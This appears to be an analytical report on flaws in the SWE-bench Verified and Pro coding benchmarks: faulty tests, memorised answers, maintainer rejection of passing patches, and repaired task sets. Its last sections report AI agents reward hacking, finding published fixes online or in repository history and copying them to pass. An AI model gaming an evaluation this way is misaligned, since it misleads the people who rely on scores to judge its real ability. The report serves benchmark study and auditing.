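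SWE-bench Verified also doesn't test how an agent copes with unfamiliar code. All 12 projects are popular and public, so a model's pretraining data probably includes their source code, documentation and discussions. Most software engineers work on private code that no model has been trained on. Finally, a project's maintainers might reject a patch that passes the tests, for example because of its style.

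### The audit: tests that ask for too much or too little freedom

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped make. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task. If any of them reported a problem, another team checked it.

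| Finding | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| No serious fault found | 40.6% | 56 |

A narrow test accepts only one way of writing the fix. An example is the Pylint task that requires `get_annotation`, a function the issue doesn't name. Pylint checks Python code and includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user reported that the tool ignored type hints and asked for the diagram to show `a : String` for a variable marked as text. The developers wrote `get_annotation` for their fix, and the new tests import it by name at the top of the file. If the function doesn't exist, Python can't load the file and none of its tests run, so an agent could make the tool draw the right diagram and still score zero.

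A wide test checks behaviour that the issue does not mention. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` finds numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it missed the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave no remainder when divided by 17, so the function should return 0 for n = 5, a = 17 × 17 and p = 17. The developers fixed this in a pull request that also resolved two other issues and made the function work when p is not prime. SWE-bench used only this user's report as the problem statement but kept the tests for all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the reported problem but failed the other tests.

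The 2024 reviewers had looked for these faults, but the three people who reviewed each of these tasks missed them or did not consider them severe. The faults were probably easier to find in the audit because it had twice as many reviewers per task and could concentrate on tasks that a strong model had failed.

### How many of the 500 tasks are faulty?

The audit found about 82 flawed tasks (0.594 × 138), or 16% of the benchmark. Brand and Denain had estimated 5% to 10% in 2025, or 25 to 50 tasks, by a similar method. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best leaderboard entries had solved, examined 40 of them, and judged 14 (35%) to be invalid. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. They reached 10% by assuming the same rate among tasks that only one or two of the five entries had solved.

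Their standard was fairly strict. They counted one task as invalid because its issue mentioned only negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes, and they thought a looser standard would bring the share of invalid tasks closer to 5%. OpenAI still found a higher rate of faults in a larger group of tasks. It used six reviewers instead of one or two, which may explain some of the difference, and the two teams may also have disagreed about what makes a task unfair.

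The 59.4% rate applies to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited and shouldn't be extended to all 500. OpenAI chose those tasks because o3 had trouble with them, which unfair tests can cause. o3 solved the other 362 consistently, so their tests must accept at least one patch that a model can write. Faults that block correct solutions should be much rarer among them.

The audit did not examine those 362 tasks, though, so they may have other faults. A model can pass an unfair test if it remembers the expected answer. Tests can also be too weak and accept an incorrect patch. Brand and Denain cite a study in which some models' patches passed the benchmark's tests but failed other tests when the researchers ran the project's whole test suite. Faulty tests can therefore make scores too high as well as too low, and 16% is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the full share of faulty tasks.

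### Asking models what they remember

Contamination is the presence of benchmark problems or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI warned about it when it released Verified, since the tasks come from public GitHub projects. The risk has grown since then because the tasks have stayed the same. Any model trained on recent internet text may have been trained on the issues, the fixes and discussions of both.

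OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a new option called `edit_only`, which the issue does not clearly specify. In its reasoning, the model wrote that Django may have added `edit_only` in version 4.1 or 4.2, that the repository was from about that time, and that it should implement the option because hidden tests would check for new behaviour. OpenAI traced this information to Django's release notes.

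To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in Verified. They were GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The procedure for each task was:

1. GPT-5 received the task's name, the issue, the gold patch and the new tests.
2. It questioned the other model for up to 15 turns and changed its approach depending on the answers. It could also write the opening words of the other model's reply, which makes a refusal less likely.
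3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the answer contained, and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong".
4. For the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in its questions.

OpenAI's staff then reviewed the examples that the company published, one for each model.

| Model | Task | What the question contained | What the model recalled |
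|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | django-11099 | The task's name | Both changed lines of the gold patch, with line numbers |
| GPT-5.2 | django-11451 | The task's name and part of the issue's title | The file, the method and the new condition |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | astropy-13236 | The task's name and the purpose of the change | The file, the method and the code that the fix removes |

The Gemini example is the clearest. The question contained nothing about the username bug except the task's name, yet the model reproduced the merged fix exactly. It also described the issue report, but incorrectly attributed to it the pattern that Django finally adopted. Grosse had proposed changing both ends of the pattern, so the model seems to have memorized the fix better than the report.

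GPT-5.2's answer differed from the gold patch, although OpenAI described it as the gold patch. The task concerns Django's login code, which should not search the database when it has no username. The fix adds a check for a missing username or password, and GPT-5.2 reproduced that check word for word but put it too early in the code. Some projects identify users by something other than a username, such as an email address. The gold patch checks for a missing name only after Django has looked for that other identifier. GPT-5.2's version checks before, so it could turn those users away. The model had labelled its patch as approximate.

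The Claude example is weaker evidence that the model had seen a solution. The fix for astropy-13236 deletes a comment and four lines of code, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted the deleted lines. An agent can read those lines in the repository before the fix, and the question had explained what the change was for. The answer shows that the model had memorised part of Astropy's source code, but it could have done so without seeing the fix.

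### What recall does to a score

A model that can recite a fix has almost certainly read it during training, but it may not need this memory to solve the task. The username bug takes a competent programmer a few minutes to fix, so a model that remembers the fix might well have found it anyway. Memory helps most when the tests check for something the issue doesn't mention, because careful work alone may not reveal a name such as `edit_only`.

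The test also differed from a normal benchmark run, in which nobody asks the agent to remember anything. GPT-5 had the answer and up to 15 attempts to elicit it from the model being tested. However, a model may use something it has read without being able to recite it, and a test like this would miss that.

OpenAI concluded that higher scores on Verified increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. Its examples show that this happens, but it did not publish how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall or how many points this added. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 of the nearly impossible tasks from memory, recalling them added 6.2 points to its score. This is a rough estimate, because GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them another way, and memory may also have helped with fair tasks.

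In April 2026, Anthropic tried to measure how much memorisation affected Claude Mythos Preview's scores. A Claude model compared each patch with the gold patch and estimated how likely it was that Mythos Preview had memorised the solution. Anthropic then removed the suspicious tasks and recalculated the scores, using several thresholds for what counted as suspicious. Mythos Preview kept its place in the ranking and its large lead over Claude Opus 4.6. Its gains were similar on private benchmarks, which could not have been in its training data.

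This is good evidence that memorisation was not the main reason for the improvement between the two models. It is weaker evidence about the absolute scores, because Opus 4.6 may also have seen the answers. Comparing patches can also miss a model that remembers only which behaviour the tests expect and writes its own code for it. Anthropic did find some memorisation. In one case the model developed and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the original and reproduced its helper functions exactly.

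A more direct check would compare a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training data ends, as Jimenez and colleagues did in 2023. This no longer works for Verified because all its tasks come from a dataset finished in October 2023, and today's models were trained on later data.

Some of what these models retain from training is also useful knowledge. Training on Django's release notes makes a model better at working on Django, just as reading them helps a programmer. But this advantage disappears in a company's private code, where the model has been trained on neither the release notes nor the fixes.

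### Scores above the supposed limit

If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible, no model could resolve more than 418 of the 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, just below that limit. Two months later, Mythos Preview scored 93.9%.

The scores below are Anthropic's own. The Claude Opus 5 score is the average of five trials and comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. The other scores come from a table in R&D World (2026). The last column shows the minimum number of the 82 flawed tasks that each model resolved on average, calculated by assuming it resolved every other task in the benchmark.

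| Model | Tasks resolved | Minimum number of flawed tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 62 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 60 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 57 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 25 |

Opus 5 therefore resolved at least three quarters of the tasks that OpenAI described as extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or person, so most of them must be possible, at least for a model with the right knowledge. Memory is one likely reason. Another is that stronger agents do more than the issue asks. An agent that studied `nthroot_mod` closely might notice that it failed for numbers that are not prime and fix that too, which would help it pass the wide tests. An agent seems less likely to come up with the name `get_annotation` without having seen it, although OpenAI allows that some models might guess it.

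Memorization could also determine the order of the leading models. Opus 5 is ahead of Fable 5 by one point, or five tasks, and remembering a few function names would be enough to produce that lead.

Fewer companies now report Verified scores. OpenAI asked other developers to stop using the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which it later audited as well. R&D World's table has no Verified score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic still reported one for Opus 5 in July 2026, but its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers only the Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal versions of SWE-bench and gives no reason for the change.

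Independent evaluators still test models on SWE-bench Verified, including Vals AI, which reports 97.0% for Opus 5. SWE-bench also still runs its official leaderboard. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" but keeps using it. Epoch AI removes later commits from each project's history, but this doesn't prevent a model from reproducing fixes it memorized in training.

Researchers who train smaller models also still use Verified, and their models have more room to improve on it. An agent that scores 64%, like the best one in the KTH study, fails at least 98 tasks in which the audit found no serious fault.

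## Maintainer review: whether patches that pass would be merged

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified mainly found tests that reject correct patches. Tests can also accept patches that a project's own developers would turn down. In March 2026, METR published a study that measured how often this happens by asking the developers.

### METR's study

METR recruited four active maintainers, the developers who decide which changes go into a project. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, a tool for running tests. The study covered 95 of the 500 Verified tasks, all from these three projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches. The SWE-bench grader had accepted 265 of them and, it appears, rejected the other 31. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models with its older framework.

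The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the old repositories. METR told them that some patches came from people, but not which ones. It removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any. The projects' automated checks no longer worked on such old code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests.

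Maintainers do not always agree about what to merge, so METR also had them review 47 of the gold patches. They accepted only 68%, although the projects had merged all of these patches years before. METR used this as a baseline:

adjusted merge rate = share of patches that maintainers would merge / 0.68

On average, the grader's scores were 24.2 points higher than the adjusted merge rates, and 34.9 points higher than the unadjusted ones. Together, these two gaps imply roughly the following averages:

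| | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|
| The grader accepted the patch | 58% |
| A maintainer would merge it | 23% |
| The same, adjusted for the human baseline | 33% |

Maintainers would merge about 39% of the agents' passing patches, compared with 68% of the human ones. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' passing patches even after adjusting for the human merge rate, though these averages put the share at 42%.

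The baseline is the least certain part of the calculation. It comes from only 47 human patches, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, which would have raised the baseline. But METR found a similar result with a more lenient standard, which counted a patch as successful if a maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being ready to merge. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, while the agents' average was 23.8 points below the grader's score, before any adjustment.

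The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so some of the difference between projects may come from how strict those two people were.

### Why maintainers said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection:

- Core functionality: the patch does not fix the problem, or has bugs of its own.
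- Breakage: the patch damages other code.
- Code quality: the patch works but is long-winded or ignores the project's conventions.

A working patch can still fail on quality. For the username bug in Django, which was not part of this study, an agent could leave both patterns unchanged and add a separate check for a final newline. That patch would pass the tests, but a maintainer would probably ask for the simpler change of editing the patterns.

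The reasons maintainers rejected passing patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would have failed the tests with earlier models passed them and fell short only on code quality, so the merge rate barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 passed about as many tasks as Opus 4, but its code quality was well below that of Anthropic's models.

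METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need.

| Model | Patches accepted by the grader | Time horizon, by the grader | Time horizon, by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
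| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The times are approximate because most Verified tasks are short and similar in length. METR does not mention adjusting the times for the human baseline, so the maintainers' general strictness may explain part of the difference.

It is much less clear whether the gap is growing, and five models are too few to settle the question. The grader's score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the adjusted merge rate, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the adjusted merge rate rose faster than the grader's score.

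### What the study leaves open

The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to a review, while human developers usually revise their work after comments. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not write acceptable patches. It thinks better prompts could fix many of the quality problems.

The study also covers only three of the 12 projects, one framework, and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models have since improved a lot. In tests by Vals AI, Claude Opus 5 resolved 90% of the Verified tasks that would take a person one to four hours. The share of its passing patches that maintainers would merge could be quite different from the study's figures.

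METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, found similar results for larger changes. METR staff reviewed an agent's work on 18 tasks from two large open-source repositories. The code often worked but was not usable as written because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. The human versions of those changes averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the maintainer study.

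### How a wrong patch can pass

A benchmark can reasonably leave style to reviewers, but some patches that maintainers rejected did not work. A wrong patch can pass the benchmark's tests for several reasons.

Sometimes the harness does not run the test file that would catch a patch's mistake. One Django task asked for session data to be encoded in an older format when a certain setting was on. An agent's patch passed the selected tests, but Django's existing code could not decode the data the patch encoded. A test in another file would have caught this.

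The selected tests may also miss cases that matter. In a task from seaborn, a charting library, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y. The test data had values missing from both at once. One agent's patch removed missing values from each input separately and raised an error if their lengths then differed, so it failed when only x had a missing value.

Developers usually write such tests to confirm their own fix, and have no reason to anticipate every wrong one. In SymPy, for example, creating an ordinary point crashed with an error about imaginary coordinates when automatic evaluation was off. The human fix corrected the check for imaginary numbers. An agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which stopped the crash but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates.

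### Running the full test suite

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all of each project's tests on 877 passing patches from three agents. They ignored tests for violations of coding conventions, such as stray spaces, and reran the relevant tests 20 times to exclude unreliable ones.

| Agent | Original score | Passing patches that failed the full suite | Corrected score |
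|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2% | 26 of 311 | 57.0% |
| Learn-by-Interact | 60.2% | 23 of 301 | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 19 of 265 | 49.2% |

These 68 failures are strong evidence because the projects' developers wrote the tests and the gold patch passes them. The three agents stayed in the same order.

A full test suite can still miss errors, so the team built a tool, PatchDiff, to find them. It gives a language model the gold patch and the agent's patch and prompts it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches, and 215 of those 260 had passed the full suite.

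A patch can differ from the gold patch and still be correct. The team examined 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. It could not decide about the other 51 because the correct behavior was unclear from the issue. If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 are wrong. Another 23 patches failed the full suite even though PatchDiff found no difference, which brings the estimate to 97 wrong patches, or 11% of all passing patches. Counting these as failures would lower the agents' scores by about 6.4 points. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the share would be about 31%.

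### Adding stronger tests

Yu and colleagues took a similar approach with UTBoost, in which a language model writes extra tests for each task. Two of the researchers then checked each case where the gold patch and an agent's patch gave different results. They found 26 Verified tasks whose tests were too weak, and 92 of the 584 passing patches for those tasks were wrong. They also corrected the program that reads the test logs, which exposed 79 wrong verdicts. The two sets of errors overlap slightly, so the corrections overturned 169 verdicts on Verified in total and changed 11 of 45 places on the leaderboard. Amazon's agent had been in first place, 0.8 points ahead of an agent called devlo, and after the corrections both had 53.6%.

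A follow-up by the same lead author found far more. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests by attacking them:

1. GPT-5 writes new tests, with particular attention to code around the fix that no test has reached.
2. It writes faulty versions of the gold patch that still pass the original tests.
3. For each faulty version that also passes the new tests, it writes another test to catch it. If the tests reject a version that works, it loosens them.

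The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 leaderboard entries. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches. Scores fell by 14.6 points on average, and all 30 entries changed rank. The top entry fell to fifth place as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%.

The old and new rankings were still similar, with a Spearman correlation of 0.82. The top five entries had been within 2.4 points of each other, so even small corrections could reorder them.

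### When stronger tests ask too much

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that adding tests can only lower the score of a fixed set of patches. A lower score therefore does not show that the new tests are better. They may have caught real mistakes, or they may require behaviour not described in the issue, a fault that OpenAI's audit found in many of the original tests. These cases are hard to tell apart. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) explain in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that a wrong patch that passes proves a test is weak, but a patch that fails may be either wrong or correct but unfairly rejected.

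SWE-ABS checked all 500 tasks by hand, found 53 where the added tests depended on details of the gold patch, and revised or removed those tests before calculating the final results. These 53 tasks are 11% of the benchmark but still account for 501 of the 2,184 rejected patches, or 23%. This is a reason to check the repaired tests again, though it does not show that they are still unfair. Wu and colleagues note that the count of 53 also does not measure how many correct patches the final tests reject.

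Even the main example in *SWE-ABS* is debatable. It involves an issue about making Django pass a PostgreSQL database password through an environment variable, which is a text setting that one program passes to another. The gold patch converts the password to text first. The original test used the password "secret", which was already text, so 25 patches passed without the conversion. They failed a new test that used a non-text password. A careful programmer might handle that case, but the paper's summary of the issue does not include it as a requirement.

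The 7.8% from the full test suites is the most reliable of these figures, but it doesn't count errors that no existing test covers. The 20% from SWE-ABS probably includes some patches that a maintainer would accept.

### What a resolve rate says about engineering work

Failing a task is stronger evidence about a patch's quality than passing one. METR's maintainers reviewed the 31 patches that the grader had rejected, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. METR did not choose these patches at random, and unfair tests cause some failures. Still, an agent that fails most tasks is unlikely to produce much usable work.

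A pass shows only that the tested behaviour works. At METR's average rates, 100 bug reports would yield 58 passing patches, and a maintainer would merge 23 of them unchanged. The other 35 might still save time, since some needed only tidying, but somebody has to review them to find out. This may help explain why METR found in early 2025 that AI tools slowed down experienced open-source developers, even though the best models could already resolve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. Some newer benchmarks, such as Senior SWE-Bench from Snorkel AI (2026), also grade code quality.

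Merged patches can also be incorrect. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches that agents wrote to make code faster, and found that 9 made no significant improvement or made the code slower. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged pull requests from agents and 5,044 from people in the same projects. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' pull requests.

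## SWE-bench Pro: harder tasks, faulty tests and looked-up answers

Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with data and tests, released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025 as a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWE-Bench Pro* that 161 of the 500 Verified tasks need only a one- or two-line change. They also wanted code that models were less likely to have trained on.

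### Longer changes and rewritten descriptions

SWE-bench Pro leaves out trivial fixes, and its gold patches change an average of 107.4 lines in 4.1 files. The public tasks use Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Each project supplies roughly 50 to 100 of them, so no project dominates the score as Django does in Verified.

The tasks come from pairs of consecutive commits, many of which had no usable bug report. People therefore wrote a description for each task, in up to three parts:

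- a problem statement in the style of a GitHub issue
- a list of requirements, based on what the tests check
- where needed, an interface, which gives the names of new functions and classes that the tests use.

In one task from Open Library, the Internet Archive's book catalogue, the agent must add a way to get a book's details from Google Books when Amazon has none. The requirements give the function's name, `stage_from_google_books`, and specify that the program must log a warning and skip the book if Google returns more than one match. Without the name, an agent could write a working feature and still fail the tests, as happened with `get_annotation` in the Pylint task in Verified.

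Deng and colleagues tested two models with and without the requirements and interface. Without them, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. The team attributes the drop to tests that only a narrow set of solutions can pass. But the extra text also specifies which cases to handle, so some of the drop may come from the task itself being harder without it. Either way, SWE-bench Pro mostly measures whether an agent can carry out a detailed specification, and is weaker evidence of how it would handle a vague report.

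### Licences and held-back tasks

Only 731 of the 1,865 tasks are public.

| Set | Tasks | Projects | Source of the code | What Scale AI publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Open-source projects with copyleft licences | Tasks and results |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Other projects of the same kind | Nothing |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Start-ups that sold their code to Scale AI | Results |

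Copyleft licences, such as the GPL, generally require anyone who distributes software containing the licensed code to release their own source code too. The team expected this requirement to deter AI companies from training on such code. But the code is still on the internet, where a company can collect it for training and an agent can find it during a test.

The held-out set is reserved for checking later whether developers have tuned their models to the public tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 resolved 17.8% of tasks in the commercial set, which is lower than its public score, but the start-ups' code may simply be harder to work on.

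### From 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, when it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The best score on Pro's public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Better models explain only part of this rise. The 23.3% matches a score Deng and colleagues report for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, with at most 50 turns and $2 per task. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page lists GPT-5 at 41.8% with high effort, up to 250 turns and no cost limit. The more generous settings therefore raised GPT-5's score by 18 points, about a third of the total rise. The leaderboard's top score is 61.5%, for Muse Spark 1.1 in mini-SWE-agent, so the 80.3% must come from a different set-up.

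### OpenAI's audit of July 2026

Five months after recommending the benchmark, OpenAI audited it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes three steps:

1. An automated filter looked at the descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks.
2. AI agents based on Codex investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the repository, which helped them tell a missing requirement from one that a programmer could infer from nearby code. A researcher then made the final decision.
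3. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed their own opinion before reading the automated analysis.

The agent review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's summary figure is about 30%. It sorted the faults into four kinds:

- Overly strict tests, which the audit of Verified called narrow, reject patches that work.
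- Underspecified descriptions leave out something that the tests check and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested change, so incomplete patches pass.
- Misleading descriptions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from Open Library in which the description specified one space but the test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

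The two reviews differed most on low coverage. The engineers chose it as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Both reviews started from the 286 flagged tasks, so the totals leave out any faults in the other 445.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and did not name a replacement. It wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

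OpenAI also had something to gain from the benchmark's decline. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in Codex, had scored 31 on Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. After Pro was replaced, GPT-5.5's index score rose from 65 to 76, and it overtook Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI's interest in the outcome is a good reason to look for outside checks on the audit, though it does not make the audit wrong.

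### How a model can pass a broken task

If every broken task were impossible, no model could score more than 72.6% by the agent review's count, or 65.9% by the engineers'. The best score is above both limits:

80.3 − 72.6 = 7.7 points, or 56 tasks

80.3 − 65.9 = 14.4 points, or 105 tasks

So at least 8 to 14 points came from tasks that reviewers judged broken. The true number is probably higher, because the model must have failed some of the sound tasks.

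Low-coverage tests make a task easier, which explains some of these passes. But low coverage is the main fault in only about 30 tasks by the agent review's count and 69 by the engineers'. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 26 to 36 tasks whose faults should have made them harder.

As in Verified, agents can often still solve a broken task. They can match the original developers' choices by following the project's conventions, by luck or from memory. They might also find the fix during the test.

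### Outside audits

Aggarwal and Hu, of Purdue University, had two language models check all 731 public tasks for overly strict tests. Each model read the description and the fail-to-pass tests, then judged whether the tests would pass every correct patch that competent developers might write if they knew the repository but had not seen the tests or the original fix. A task was flagged only if both models judged that some correct patch could fail.

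They flagged 258 tasks, or 35%, compared with 23% of SWE-bench Verified. The 35% is higher than OpenAI's estimate for all four kinds of fault together, but their standard is stricter. In 143 of the 258 tasks, the fault is fairly mild, for example a test that requires one exact wording of a message. The other 115, or 16% of the benchmark, have tests that depend on how the developers wrote their fix, for example by calling a private function.

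The method caught 35 of 45 Pro tasks that another team had already repaired for this fault, and it wrongly flagged 4% of a set of sound Verified tasks. Its false-alarm rate on Pro is unknown. The best evidence that the flags identify real faults also comes from Verified. When a model loosened the flagged tests there, 61% of the patches that had failed only those tests passed. When a model was made to loosen tests on tasks that neither model had flagged, only 29% of patches passed.

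Datacurve audited Pro's grading and reports 8% false positives and 25% false negatives, which VentureBeat describes as a wrong verdict on about a third of the attempts reviewed. Datacurve makes a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, which replaced Pro in Artificial Analysis's index, but *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a separate benchmark, also rejected many Pro tasks. *SWEPatchTest* evaluates tests that AI systems write, which requires reliable official tests for comparison. It used a language model to score each Pro task's tests out of 100, and only 461 of the 731 tasks reached the required 80.

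These audits define a bad task differently, so their similar totals are partly a coincidence, but none of them suggests that faults are rare.

### Scale AI's repaired version

Scale Labs' page for the original benchmark does not mention OpenAI's audit. In October 2026, Scale AI and another company, Reflection AI, released SWE-Bench Pro V2, which was in effect Scale AI's response to the audit. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the public tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the set.

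| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the description does not state | 119 | 22 |
| Description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Description gives away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Fault in the grading program or the container | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 66% is much higher than OpenAI's 30% mainly because it includes repairs to the grading software. For instance, some Go tasks ran the whole project's tests and could run out of memory. The first three rows correspond roughly to OpenAI's four kinds of fault and add up to 190 tasks, or 26%. This is close to the 27.4% from OpenAI's agent review, though the two lists may not contain the same tasks.

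The team hired 23 engineers, who spent 404 hours on the flagged tasks. When a test checked something the description didn't mention, they added it to the description and left the test unchanged. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the gold patch, then had to solve the task from the revised description. The team kept the change only if that solution passed.

One repaired task comes from Vuls, a program that scans computers for known security flaws. The test included a Mac application stored as `Sample.app` whose name the program could not read, and it required the result `Sample`. The old description did not include the instruction to remove `.app`, and no agent passed in the runs before the repair. Once the description included it, all five systems passed. The tests for a task from Flipt, a tool for turning software features on and off, were too lenient, because a new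 cache could pass them without storing anything. The engineers did not write new tests, so the team discarded the task.

Each of the 642 remaining tasks has now been solved by at least one system, which is strong evidence that they can all be solved. Claude Opus 5's 99.4% on V2 can't be compared with the earlier 80.3%, because the task descriptions now include more of what the tests check. To separate models better, the team also picked out 51 hard tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

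### Looking up the fix

Every task in the public set comes from a change that a project has already published. An agent with access to the internet or to the repository's later history can sometimes find that change and copy it. Unlike contamination, this does not require the model to have seen the fix in training.

Jain measured the effect for Cursor in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. "Reward hacking" means getting the reward, here a pass, without doing the intended work. Cursor has a commercial interest in the result because it sells coding tools and promotes its own benchmark, CursorBench, which uses code that is not public. However, Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the worst result.

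An AI agent read all 731 of Claude Opus 4.8's maximum-effort attempts without first being told which had passed. Opus had found the merged fix or the corrected file on the web in 57% of the attempts, and had taken the fix from the repository's history in 9%. Of the successful attempts, 63% had used a fix found in one of these ways.

Jain then reran the benchmark with the history sealed and internet access restricted, and did the same with SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in several programming languages. Each cell gives the normal score, then the sealed one.

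| Model | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7%, then 54.0% | 79.2%, then 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1%, then 73.0% | 91.2%, then 82.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 77.8%, then 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Less than 1 point lower | 76.3%, then 76.1% |

Opus 4.8 solved about 637 tasks on SWE-bench Pro, roughly 401 of them (63%) with a fix it had found. In the sealed run it solved only about 103 fewer. If all the lost passes were among those 401 tasks, the model could solve about three quarters of them without looking up the fix. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern in another leading model, which copied the published fix in 351 solved tasks. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them (68%). Copying a fix therefore does not show that the model needed it, and discarding every such pass would make the model's score too low.

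Looked-up fixes may also explain many of the passes on broken tasks. Opus 4.8's sealed score of 73.0% is almost exactly what a model would get by solving every task that OpenAI's agent review classified as sound and no others. The match could be a coincidence, since the model surely failed some sound tasks and passed some broken ones.

### Which models look up answers

Jain concludes that the behaviour is far more common in newer models, although GPT models showed smaller gaps. Other results make this less certain. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon's AWS AI Labs, found that removing later history lowered SWE-bench Pro scores by up to 6.9 points. The largest drop, from 57.5% to 50.6%, was for Opus 4.6, whose score barely changed in Cursor's experiment.

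The prompts may explain the disagreement. Gupta and colleagues encouraged heavy tool use by Claude models, with instructions such as "make 50+ tool calls". In Cursor's tests, models tried to find the answer more often when prompted to keep working without stopping. A model that makes more tool calls has more chances to come across the fix.

Claude Opus 5, the newest model in these studies, also looked for answers less often. With the network open, only 32 of its 642 attempts on V2 contacted a code-hosting site, and 25 downloaded the task's own repository. These results are not directly comparable with those for Opus 4.8, because Dan and colleagues had already removed the later history and the prompts were different.

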